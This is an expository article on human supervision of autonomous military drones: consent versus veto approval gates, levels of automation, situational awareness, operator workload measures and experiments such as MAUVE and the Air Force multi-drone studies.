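# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous military vehicles: approval gates, displays and operator workload

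## Operator authority, situational awareness and workload

In human-on-the-loop supervision, uncrewed vehicles can operate by themselves while a person, called the operator, watches and can step in. This appeals to armed forces mostly because it could reduce the number of people needed to run the vehicles. *Human-Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), which surveyed 53 works for Canada's defence research agency, reported that most uncrewed military vehicles still needed several people each and that putting one person in charge of many remained a goal. Researchers study how much authority the operator should have, and whether the operator can still follow the mission and keep up with the work.

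Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, describes the operator's job in OPS-USERS, a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The operator's map shows four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. At a busy moment, a "Replan" button might flash green and an alert sound, meaning that the automated planner, the software that assigns tasks to vehicles and proposes schedules, has found a schedule that scores at least five percent better than the current one. The new schedule takes effect only if the operator opens and accepts it. Meanwhile, the boat may have detected a target, and the operator has to look at the sensor picture, mark the target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and give it a priority. The command centre may also have sent a question through the chat window.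 If the target is hostile, the armed drone will later fly to it, another window will open, and the drone will hold its fire until the operator approves.

None of this is difficult taken singly. The trouble is that each decision takes the operator's eyes off the rest of the map.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system stops somewhere in the cycle until the operator acts or gives approval. With a human on the loop, the system can complete the cycle alone while the operator watches and may interrupt. With the human out of the loop, nobody can interrupt. The US directive on autonomous weapons sorts weapons along similar lines. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who formally has control but has lost track of what the system is doing, which can happen even while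 the operator is approving its actions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on how people and computers share a control task, uses the phrase in this second sense.

Labels such as "on the loop" fit single actions better than whole systems. The OPS-USERS vehicles search, track targets, return to base for fuel and divide tasks among themselves without the operator's approval. The operator is on the loop for these actions, but must approve each new schedule and every weapon launch. These are approval gates, points at which the system cannot proceed until the operator agrees. Many studies of "on the loop" supervision contain such gates, so a reader who relies on the label alone will misjudge how much the operator had to do.

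*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a scheme from earlier work with three nested control loops. The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable. The next is navigation, which covers routes, threat areas and times on target. The outermost is management of the mission and payload. Monitoring the vehicles' health is part of all three. An operator who has to work in the flight loop has little attention left for anything else, so supervising several vehicles means automating flight and routine navigation and keeping the operator mainly on the mission. Authority can differ between loops. For example, a designer may let the system reroute a drone around a threat unless the operator objects, but require the operator's consent before it releases any weapon.

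### Ten levels of automation

The usual scale for operator authority has ten levels and originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote control of underwater vehicles. The levels are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
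| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Proposes one option | Takes it up or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its proposal after a set time | May veto until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
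| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

Most of the argument about supervising military vehicles concerns levels 5 and 6. At level 5, management by consent, the system carries out a proposed action only if the operator approves it. At level 6, management by exception, the system carries out the action unless the operator vetoes it in time. The two levels are nearly equivalent for an operator who reads every proposal promptly, but when the operator is too busy to respond, the system acts only at level 6.

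Suppose a rerouting proposal arrives with a thirty-second limit while the operator is spending forty seconds on a sensor picture. Under consent, the drone keeps flying towards the threat for those forty seconds while the proposal waits. Under veto, the drone turns after thirty seconds, although nobody has read the proposal. For a route, the delay is probably the worse outcome, since a drone that turned needlessly can turn back. For a weapon, acting on an unread proposal is probably worse. The length of the veto period matters as much as its existence. An operator with two seconds to object is in practice at level 7 and learns of the action afterwards, while one with an hour has almost as much control as under consent, provided they read the proposal.

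The scale is coarse, and Clare notes that Sheridan later called it too narrow, because a person and a machine can share a task. It also grades only the choice of an action. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, places that choice in a sequence of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A system can leave the decision to the operator but still determine, by filtering information, what the operator gets to decide about.

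Clare therefore describes OPS-USERS with a different taxonomy, based on who keeps the decision process moving, who generates the options and who makes the final choice. The operator alone decides when to replan, the planner does most of the work of generating options, and the operator makes the final choice. Unlike the number 5, this taxonomy distinguishes a system that interrupts the operator with each proposal from one that leaves the proposal waiting behind a flashing button. Both systems can require consent, but the operator's work will be quite different under the two.

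### Situational awareness

An approval means little if the operator does not know what is going on. This knowledge is usually called situational awareness. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) give the standard division into three levels, which are perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator perceives that an armed drone is low on fuel, comprehends that the same drone has a hostile target on its task list, and projects that it will have to turn back before reaching the target. An operator who has only perceived the fuel level will see nothing wrong with a proposed schedule that ignores it.

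The levels of situational awareness above perception matter more as vehicles make more of their own decisions. Draper and van Breda, introducing the work of a NATO group on supervisory control, write that operators of such vehicles will have to judge quickly whether the vehicles' decisions were appropriate and what they mean for the whole mission.

Researchers test situational awareness in several ways. They may ask the operator questions during the mission; Clare sent them through the chat window and scored the share answered correctly. They may freeze the simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens, and ask where everything is and what is about to happen, a technique developed by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Or they may provide new information and score whether the operator acts on it. Clare also used this method. Four targets in each mission started as unknown,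 and chat messages later revealed whether they were friendly or hostile. The score was the share of those found that the operator then relabelled correctly.

All three methods have drawbacks. Questions during the mission add to the operator's work and may draw attention to what the researcher is asking about. A freeze gives the operator time to answer but interrupts the mission and relies on memory. The third method, checking whether the operator acts on a message, partly measures workload, because an operator who fails to act may have missed the message or may have understood it but been too busy with a weapon approval to act.

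The choice of awareness test can change the result. In Clare's thesis, thirty participants, recruited among students and researchers at MIT, each flew two simulated missions of twenty minutes. Ten used a planner with fixed priorities, ten could choose one priority for it, and ten could choose several. Operators who could choose one priority did no better on the chat questions than those with the fixed planner (p = 0.551), but they did better at relabelling targets (p = 0.019). Both tests rest on few observations per person, with at most four targets to relabel in each mission.

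### Workload

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies study of air traffic control, notes that workload is hard to define precisely. Some researchers use the term to mean the demands a task places on the operator, some the effort the operator puts in, and some the performance that results. Experiments on supervising vehicles repeatedly use three measures, which reflect this disagreement.

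Utilization is the simplest of them:

utilization = time the operator is busy ÷ total mission time

Utilization depends on which activities count as busy. Clare's experiment counted operators as busy when they were creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, using the chat window or replanning, but not when they were watching the map. The groups' average utilization ranged from 39% to 46%, or eight to nine minutes out of twenty. The figure would be the same whether operators spent the other eleven or twelve minutes closely following the four vehicles or not paying attention.

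That is a large omission, because much of the job is watching. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of automated road vehicles, attributes the wide range of earlier estimates, from two to twelve vehicles per person, largely to experiments that mixed monitoring with interaction. To study monitoring by itself, it had 24 participants monitor between three and nine simulated vehicles. Leaving out monitoring also skews the comparison between consent and veto. An operator who reads a proposal carefully and approves it creates a log entry, but one who reads it just as carefully and lets the veto period run out may leave none. Some of the time that a veto system appears to save could therefore be unrecorded reading time.

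Cummings and Mitchell also object that utilization is a "gross measure" because it lumps together different kinds of interaction. A minute of routine chat counts as much as a minute spent deciding whether to fire.

A second approach is to time the operator's responses to a side task, on the reasoning that someone with spare attention will answer sooner. This can reveal differences that utilization does not show. Nearly four minutes into one of Clare's missions, operators with the fixed planner took 22 seconds on average to answer a chat question, while the other two groups took about 9, yet utilization did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.34). But a side task measures only single moments. Two of the four timed prompts in that mission showed a difference, and none did in the other mission. An operator may also sensibly put off a chat message because something else is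 more urgent, in which case the delay reflects priorities more than spare capacity. The method also overlaps somewhat with the awareness tests, since Clare used chat questions for both, taking the delay as a sign of workload and the correctness as a sign of awareness.

The third measure of workload is the operator's own rating. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Unlike utilization, these ratings can include the strain of watching, because the operator can report it. But they don't show when workload was high. Lee, Kolling and Lewis point out in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* that such ratings describe a whole session, so five frantic minutes and fifteen quiet ones go into one number.

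Workload ratings can also be insensitive to real differences. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) summarises a NASA simulation in which twelve licensed pilots acted as remote operators of either four or twelve air taxis and communicated with air traffic control by voice, data link or both. With twelve aircraft, the ratings were close to the top of the scale, leaving little room to register higher workload. The ratings did not differ significantly between communication methods, although voice brought much faster responses and the most errors. With only twelve participants, the study could have missed a real difference in perceived workload.

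### The 70% threshold

Papers on multi-vehicle control often state that performance suffers once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell said this in 2008, citing several earlier studies. Lee and colleagues trace the figure to Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic control, which treated the controller as a server in a queue and found that delays rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found a similar decline in performance above 70% among people redirecting simulated cruise missiles, and a 2010 experiment with planning software and several uncrewed vehicles reproduced the effect. Based on these results, Lee and colleagues call the threshold robust.

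It is less clear what the threshold is a threshold of. In the simplest queueing model, where tasks arrive at random and one person handles them one at a time, the average wait before a task gets attention is

average wait = average task time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is utilization. At 50% a task waits for as long as an average task takes. At 70% it waits 2.3 times as long, at 80% four times, at 90% nine times. Saephan and Sadler applied this model to one operator's radio calls for a fleet of air taxis, each call lasting about 14 seconds. With eight aircraft the operator was busy 55% of the time and calls waited 17 seconds on average. Ten aircraft meant 68% and 30 seconds, and twelve meant 80% and 56 seconds. The real waits would be longer, because the model allows no time for switching from one call to the next.

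The curve steepens continuously, with no threshold at 70%, which is roughly where most people would start to call it steep. The model does not include fatigue or confusion, so the waits would lengthen in the same way for an operator who never slowed down or made a mistake. Schmidt's delays therefore result mainly from arithmetic, while the missile experiment concerned the performance of actual people, and the agreement between the two numbers may be partly luck.

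Lee and colleagues gave 28 participants from the student community in Pittsburgh a simplified air traffic task. Participants worked continuously for stretches of 75 seconds to four minutes, with short breaks between them, and utilization was recalculated from the start of each break. Errors rose linearly with utilization, with no sudden jump. By the fitted equation, the chance of an error rose from about 28% at 33% utilization to about 36% at 90%. They found no sign that the effect built up from one stretch to the next. These results count against the idea that errors rise sharply past some level of utilization, but they don't refute the 70% rule, because every stretch ended at about 90% and nobody worked a long session at, say, 50%.

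The experiment arose from a practical concern that average utilization doesn't show when an operator is busy. An operator with 70% utilization over twenty minutes could work for fourteen minutes and then rest for six, or alternate twice between seven minutes of work and three of rest. If a vehicle needs a decision in the tenth minute, the operator would be busy under the first schedule but free under the second.

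Saephan and Sadler repeat the 70% limit and a lower bound of 40%, below which performance is also supposed to degrade. They say it is unclear whether either applies to the operations they model, and that the best range may depend heavily on the application. Their caution seems right. The 70% figure is useful as a warning that tasks are about to start queueing, but it is a poor basis for certifying that an operator at 65% is safe. Clare's operators, at around 40%, were well below 70% and still differed in how fast they answered and how much they noticed.

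### Overload and too much automation

Operators supervise poorly when they have either too much or too little to do. An overloaded operator leaves vehicles waiting. In a simulation with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that higher utilization was associated with longer waits caused by lapses in the operator's attention, in addition to the time tasks spend in a queue. More automation can reduce the load, but an operator with too little to do stops following events. Cummings and Mitchell describe awareness as falling under high workload, because tasks compete for attention, and under low workload, because of boredom and complacency. Porat and colleagues add loss of skill and even higher mental workload to the drawbacks of heavy automation. Chen and colleagues remark that at level 10, where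 the operator has no say, supervision becomes a vigilance task, which people perform badly.

The tasks that take up an operator's time are often the ones that keep the operator informed. Identifying a target by hand takes half a minute, but the operator then knows what the target is and where. Intermediate levels of automation are one proposed compromise, and the 1999 experiment on control tasks is part of that line of research. The balance is harder to achieve with more vehicles. In the Canadian survey, larger numbers of vehicles generally raised workload and lowered awareness but had an inconsistent effect on task performance, so good mission scores do not show that the operator had a manageable workload or was aware of the situation.

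Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, is the danger that bears most directly on approval gates. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. The aid improved their work on both the faults and a side task, but about half of them followed it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Those who had worked with the most automated version were also worse at taking over by hand. The experiment did not involve weapons, so the proportion should not be applied to military operators. The pattern is harder to dismiss, because people have good reason to stop checking an aid that is usually right and saves them time.

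Clare links the bias to automated planners in particular, saying it can arise when people cannot see how the software reached its solution or whether that solution is good, especially under time pressure. These conditions largely apply to the flashing button. An operator who also has a target to identify and a message to answer can approve the new schedule with a click, and the system will record the approval even if the operator never compared the new schedule with the old one.

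## Approval versus veto: the US Air Force multi-drone experiments

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, tested whether operators of simulated drones check what they approve by planting bad recommendations and counting how many the operators rejected. They compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control. The study was an early one in a line of work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio. Researchers there first looked for the best level of automation, and later studied what happens when levels differ between tasks or change during a mission.

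### Consent, veto and manual control

Twelve people took part in the 2002 experiment. Each flew nine missions that involved recognising and identifying targets, one for each combination of the three kinds of control with one, two or four drones. The decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, so comparing the two aids means comparing separate groups, presumably of six people each.

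The researchers measured mission efficiency, the share of events the operator handled, the share of bad recommendations the operator rejected, and the damage the drones took. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, their awareness on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the automation out of 100.

Consent did best on most of the performance measures. Bray-Miners and colleagues summarise that operators using consent had higher mission efficiency, caught more of the aid's mistakes and lost fewer hit points than those using veto or manual control. Operators handled a larger share of events under both consent and veto than under manual control, which is unsurprising because the system pointed the events out. That share fell as the number of drones rose, and performance dropped most steeply under manual control. The less accurate aid lowered mission efficiency but had no significant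 overall effect on the other performance scores.

The result on rejected recommendations is the most relevant to approval gates, but it rests on little data. Participants whose aid was always right had no wrong recommendations to reject, so the comparison must come from the other group, whose aid was wrong one time in twenty.

Manual control had the lowest workload ratings with one drone and the highest with four. Reading and answering recommendations is probably extra work for an operator who could easily do the job alone, and worthwhile only when there is too much to do by hand. Awareness and trust also depended on the combination of control mode and number of drones, and on the accuracy of the aid. However, participants rated their own awareness, and they could not report anything they had failed to notice.

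### Attempts to find the difference again

Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff's group did not find the same advantage for consent. They also object that both studies applied a single level of automation to the whole job, from navigation to payload, so it is hard to tell which part of the operator's work consent had helped.

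Bray-Miners and colleagues describe a larger comparison by Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009). Sixty people supervised one, two or four simulated drones under either consent or veto, with about ten people in each combination. Their main task was to check images that an automatic target recogniser had labelled. They also responded to a mode indicator and watched for unidentified aircraft. Operators with four drones were slower and less accurate than those with two, while operators with one and two drones performed similarly. The only significant difference between consent and veto was that operators processed images faster under consent.

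Even that difference is hard to interpret, because an operator who agrees with a label can finish with the image immediately under consent but may let the time run out under veto. The longer processing times could therefore reflect the countdown rather than how carefully operators looked. Liu and colleagues suspected that their measures were too insensitive and their trials too short to reveal other effects.

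*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared the two arrangements among pilots, people with air traffic control experience and people from the human factors field, and found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness. Because it is a single student thesis, it is weak evidence that the arrangements do not differ. Still, the general case for consent rests mainly on a 2002 study of twelve people, and a designer who prefers consent for weapons needs the separate argument that an unread proposal should not lead to an attack.

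### Slow checks and missed errors

The laboratory's later experiments used a simulator that could set the level of automation for each task separately. Johnson, Leen and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, built it with several levels for each of four jobs: assigning tasks to drones, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. This partly answered the objection about single levels. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review the experiments that followed.

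In the first, participants planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking the recommendations of an aid they knew was imperfect. Checking a route can take as long as making one if the display does not explain why the software chose it. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that highly automated systems especially need an efficient way to communicate the reasons for their recommendations.

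A later experiment with more demanding tasks had nearly the opposite result. Participants using the more automated route planner became complacent and, for instance, missed an error that came after a series of correct routes. The planner's reliability mattered less to participants who did more of the routing themselves. The two results may differ because people check an aid they have reason to doubt and stop checking once it has been right for a while, but neither experiment tested this directly.

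The kind of mistake an aid makes also affects how people use it. Bray-Miners and colleagues describe experiments by Wickens and Dixon, mostly with student pilots, on drone systems that flagged targets or faults. When the system raised many false alarms, participants stopped leaving their current task to respond. Because it rarely missed a target or fault, they also overlooked the few it did miss. If an automated planner keeps offering pointless schedule changes, an operator might similarly dismiss them, yet assume the schedule is fine whenever the planner offers none.

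The Air Force researchers also tried to make the mission easier to follow by adding a timeline to a control station for four drones. The timeline had one coloured bar per drone and another set of bars for the surveillance missions, and the operator could assign a mission by dragging its bar onto a drone. Operators performed better on all twelve types of task, and significantly better on eight, than with a station that relied mainly on the map and separate windows. Some of the gains were on tasks in other windows, which Ruff and Calhoun take as a sign that the timeline had freed attention. The missions were fairly simple, with one drone to each and few deadlines, so the result does not show that a timeline would help as much when several drones must strike a target together.

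### Different levels for different tasks

Two of the experiments varied how much the software did in each of two linked tasks. Whenever new places to photograph came up, participants first divided them among the drones and then rerouted the drones to reach them. Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels of automation were similar than when one was high and the other low. The first of these experiments was not very taxing, so the researchers repeated it with harder work. The same advantage then appeared across several tasks.

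Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which the operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. An operator who has just watched the software divide up the tasks may wait for it to finish the routes as well, which it will not do.

This is awkward for a design that puts routes under veto and weapons under consent, even if there are good reasons for the difference. The operator has to remember, even when busiest, that doing nothing approves a route but does not approve the use of a weapon. The experiments do not show how serious that confusion would be, because they compared high and low automation of planning tasks and did not combine veto for routes with consent for weapons. It is also unclear when two different tasks are automated to the same level. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether offering several choices for assigning tasks is equivalent to offering several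 choices for a route.

### Letting the level change

If no fixed level of automation suits a whole mission, the level could change as the work changes. In adaptive automation the software changes the level, and in adaptable automation the operator changes it.

The laboratory's adaptive system tracked performance on five types of task and used it to set the level of automation for analysing images. Participants did better on image analysis and other tasks than with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive system. But the level rose more often than it fell, because more automation tended to improve the scores, which made the criteria for reducing it harder to meet. This tended to keep participants at high levels, where complacency is more likely. When the researchers made it easier for the level to fall, participants spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and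 more accurately than with a fixed level.

Any change in the level of automation might have helped simply by making people more attentive. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared a group whose level changed with their performance to a group whose level changed with elapsed time. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but the experiment could not settle the question because it had only 24 participants and the first group also had more changes. The researchers recommended a follow-up with a yoked design, in which each person in one group would get the same changes as a partner in the other.

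Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Bray-Miners and colleagues report a sixteen-person experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser on supervising air and ground vehicles. In one condition, a target-recognition aid came on halfway through for everybody. In another, it came on only for people who had been missing changes on the map, and participants detected changes better and felt less workload. But when Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar had 32 people work with a simulated mine-disposal system, awareness was lower after each change of automation than before it. Raising automation because an operator is struggling may therefore make the mission harder to follow when the operator most needs to understand it.

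Letting the operator choose had a smaller effect. In a 2012 experiment, participants could change the level of the image task at any time through a window on the screen. Compared with when the software chose the level, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere but slightly slower at the image task. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps the operator involved, but that managing the levels adds work.

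In the same experiment, highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which they had to respond only to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted ones chose a middle level that required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong, but it may be due to chance, because the laboratory compared several personality traits with many measures in these studies. If it is real, an adaptable system could run under consent during one shift and under veto during the next because the operators differ in temperament. That may be acceptable for sorting images, but a commander would presumably want to fix the level in advance for weapons.

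The laboratory also developed FLEX-IT, a control station that gave operators a much wider range of choice. They could fly a drone with stick and throttle, speak a command that set off planning for a whole series of automated tasks, or switch to modes in between. Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration found it promising. In a later trial with several simulated drones, pilots and video-game players agreed, but said it needed to be more flexible and easier to use. One intermediate mode let the operator draw a drone's coming path as a bendable line on the map, typically in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this took about 90% less of the operator's time than flying the path would have. Their estimate compares measured drawing times with hypothetical flying times, so it indicates how much attention the mode might free but not how operators would use it.

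### Why approval can fail as a check

Requiring consent can protect awareness because the system stops after each proposal until the operator responds. To judge the proposal, the operator must turn from other tasks, find the drone on the map, see what it is doing and think about what it would do next, which exercises all three levels of situational awareness. Under veto, the system proceeds even if the operator misses a proposal, so there is less to prompt the operator to check. Operators in the later MAUVE experiment at MIT destroyed targets by mistake under management by exception, which is the kind of error to expect if operators check less under veto.

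Some of the apparent benefit of a forced check may instead come from operators having more attention to spare. In the 1999 experiment on levels of automation, Endsley and Kaber gave thirty people a simulated task of selecting and clearing targets. Bray-Miners and colleagues report that participants understood the situation better and had less workload when the computer chose an action and carried it out with their consent. But the same was true at several levels where the computer chose alone, and the apparent reason was that participants no longer had to make the selection themselves. The consent setting was also among those where performance fell after the automation failed, so agreeing to each action had not kept people ready to do the task by hand.

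The sequence breaks down if the operator clicks without reading, and a good aid makes this tempting. The cost of catching a mistake by checking every proposal is roughly

checking time per mistake caught = time per check ÷ share of proposals that are wrong

Suppose a check takes fifteen seconds and always reveals a mistake. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, as in the 2002 experiment, the operator spends five minutes checking for each mistake caught. At 99% it is 25 minutes, and at 99.9% it is more than four hours. A busy operator will notice the time spent checking long before seeing any benefit. An operator who skips the checks gets no immediate correction, because nearly all the unread approvals turn out well. Approval then becomes routine, and the operator is out of practice at judging proposals when a bad one arrives.

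Improving the aid does reduce the total number of mistakes, and that may be a good tradeoff for most routing decisions. It is a worse tradeoff for weapons, because a single mistake can kill people and the approval gate exists mainly to catch rare mistakes.

Even operators who try to check a recommendation can do it poorly under time pressure. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots under time pressure made airline-style cockpit decisions faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information they had and relied on whatever stood out most. The recommendation is often the most prominent item on a supervisor's screen, so an operator in a hurry may start from it and look only for confirmation. A consent system has no built-in deadline, but operators often face one during a mission, as when a target is about to move or a missile appears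 to be approaching.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what this can look like in combat. Patriot is an air-defence missile system, not a fleet of vehicles, so the comparison covers only how people supervise an automated judgement when they have little time to stop it. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. US Central Command's investigation concluded that operators had also mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's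 operating protocol as largely automatic and reported that operators had learned in training to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft over Iraq, and the task force called for more operator involvement and control. The Tornado case was in one respect closer to consent than to veto, since the crew decided to fire, but they did not catch the system's mistake.

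## MAUVE: four levels of decision support for one operator and four armed drones

The early Air Force comparisons of consent and veto applied one level of automation to the operator's whole job. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) kept the drones' flying and navigation the same for everyone and varied only the help operators received with the schedule and the weapons. Their simulator at MIT, called MAUVE (the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), puts one operator in charge of four armed drones attacking enemy air defences.

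### The strike schedule

Each drone starts with a route, a list of targets and a time slot for each target. When it reaches a target, it circles until it receives orders to arm and then to fire. Arming should happen in a ten-second window and firing in the next twenty seconds. Each step takes three to seven seconds. Some targets also need a 45-second pass to assess the damage, which the drone makes by itself if the operator has scheduled it. A drone that misses its slot keeps circling until the operator sends it elsewhere, so an operator who forgets a drone for a few minutes can miss several targets.

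One screen shows a map with the drones, their routes, the targets and the threat areas, which can appear, change size or vanish during the mission. The other shows the decision support, each drone's status, messages from the drones and a chat window for commanders' orders and questions. At every level of automation, the operator changes routes and adds or removes targets by hand.

The operator can also ask for a delay to a target's time slot, either because a drone is running late or because several drones will need attention at once. The request goes to a simulated higher authority, and the chance of approval is

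P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. The chance is about 12% with one minute left, 49% with five minutes and 86% with fifteen. Participants did not know the formula, only that early requests did better. An answer takes five seconds, and the operator can then ask again as often as they like. Approval moves the slot back by 30 seconds or more, which can make the same drone late for its later targets.

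### What the operator decides at each level

At the manual level, the decision support is a text table. For each drone, it lists the next action due and up to four upcoming targets with their time slots and expected arrival times. The operator has to compare two clock times to find out whether a drone will be late, and compare rows to see whether two drones will need attention at the same time.

At the passive level, the software only draws a timeline for each drone, showing the same information for the next fifteen minutes. Coloured blocks mark the arming, firing and damage-assessment periods, and small symbols mark arrivals. If the arrival symbol is to the right of the firing block, the drone will be late.

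The active level adds an algorithm that predicts when two or more drones will be arming, firing or assessing damage at the same time. It leaves those periods in full colour, mutes the rest of the timeline and recommends a target to delay. The operator can take the advice, solve the problem another way or ignore it. Following the advice always removes that clash but sometimes creates another.

At the super active level, the timeline shows no predictions or recommendations, but the software arms and fires by itself whenever the simulator's rules of engagement (the orders on when and against which targets force may be used) allow it. In practice, the drone must be at its assigned target at the right time. Up to thirty seconds before the software acts, a box with a countdown appears beside the timeline, and the operator can veto the action.

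| Level | Schedule display | Who suggests delays | Arming and firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Text table | Operator | Operator orders each one |
| Passive | Timeline | Operator | Operator orders each one |
| Active | Timeline with predicted overload | Software, for the operator to take up or ignore | Operator orders each one |
| Super active | Timeline | Operator | Software acts unless the operator vetoes |

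Mitchell and colleagues match these levels to 1, 2, 4 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. However, the levels do not form a single progression, because the active level helps with the schedule, while the super active level drops that help and takes over the weapons. The active and super active levels are each easiest to compare with the passive level, which has the same basic timeline.

None of the four levels is strictly management by consent, since the software never proposes an attack for the operator to approve. The manual, passive and active levels do have approval gates at the same point, where the drone reports that it is ready to arm or fire and waits for an order. In their journal article on the experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell treat the active level as the nearest equivalent of the consent condition in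 the 2002 Air Force study, and contrast its poor results with the good ones there. But the active software recommended only delays, so its results are weak evidence about whether people should approve weapon releases.

### The experiment

Twelve people took part, ten men and two women. Nine were officers or officer trainees and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated military drones. Each learned one level of automation in 90 to 120 minutes of training and then flew two thirty-minute missions with it. Both missions had nineteen targets, and the simulation ran at about four times real speed.

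The slow mission had seven replanning events, Mitchell and colleagues' term for unexpected events such as a new target, a new threat area or a drone failure that required a return to base. The fast mission had thirteen, sometimes two or three within a minute.

Only three of the twelve participants used each level, so a single strong or weak participant could account for a difference between levels. The effects of tempo are more reliable because everyone flew both missions. The results below, from Mitchell and colleagues, show this contrast. A smaller p-value means chance alone is less likely to produce a difference this large.

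| Measure | Best level | Worst level | p, between levels | p, between tempos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | Super active | Active | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Awareness, from observers' ratings | Super active | Active | 0.112 | 0.002 |
| Self-rated workload | Super active, passive | Active, manual | 0.779 | below 0.001 |
| Time to answer chat questions | Passive | Manual | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Mistaken destruction of targets | Active, passive | Manual, super active | 0.878 | 0.034 |

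### Scores, workload and awareness

Operators earned points, up to a maximum of 1,000, for destroying targets and assessing damage, and lost points for mistakes. In the slow mission, they performed about equally well at all four levels of support. In the fast mission, operators with super active support scored highest and those with active support scored lowest, and only the difference between those two levels was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

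Later papers on the same experiment make stronger claims. Cummings and Mitchell report that the active level did significantly worse than all the others in the fast mission. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, 2007) gives p = 0.027 for the difference between the active and passive levels, which the 2005 report did not find significant. The discrepancy may be due to the 2005 analysis correcting for multiple comparisons. The active level probably did hurt these operators' performance, but comparing two groups of three people cannot show how large the effect would be in a wider group.

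Of the measures in the table, only response times to chat questions differed clearly between the levels. Manual operators were slower than passive and active ones, as expected, since they had to work out the schedule from a table. More surprisingly, super active operators were no faster than manual ones, although the software was arming and firing for them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that following events they were not directing took more mental effort. They may also have been watching the map and delayed answering the chat. In either case, the veto arrangement did not obviously free their attention for another task.

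The awareness results come from observers' ratings. The researchers also asked twelve questions per mission through the chat window, but dropped them because the answers did not agree with the ratings. (Cummings and Mitchell's journal article attributes the awareness results to the chat questions, with the same p-values.) The ratings combined four things: flying into threat areas without reacting, leaving drones waiting at targets, missing targets through inattention, and the share of unexpected events handled successfully. An operator who performs badly will nearly always get a low rating on such a scale, so it is unsurprising that awareness and performance ranked the same levels best and worst.

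Operators at the super active level did better than the others on the half of the scale about the current situation. They had fewer actions to carry out and more time to look at the map. They did no better on the half about anticipating events.

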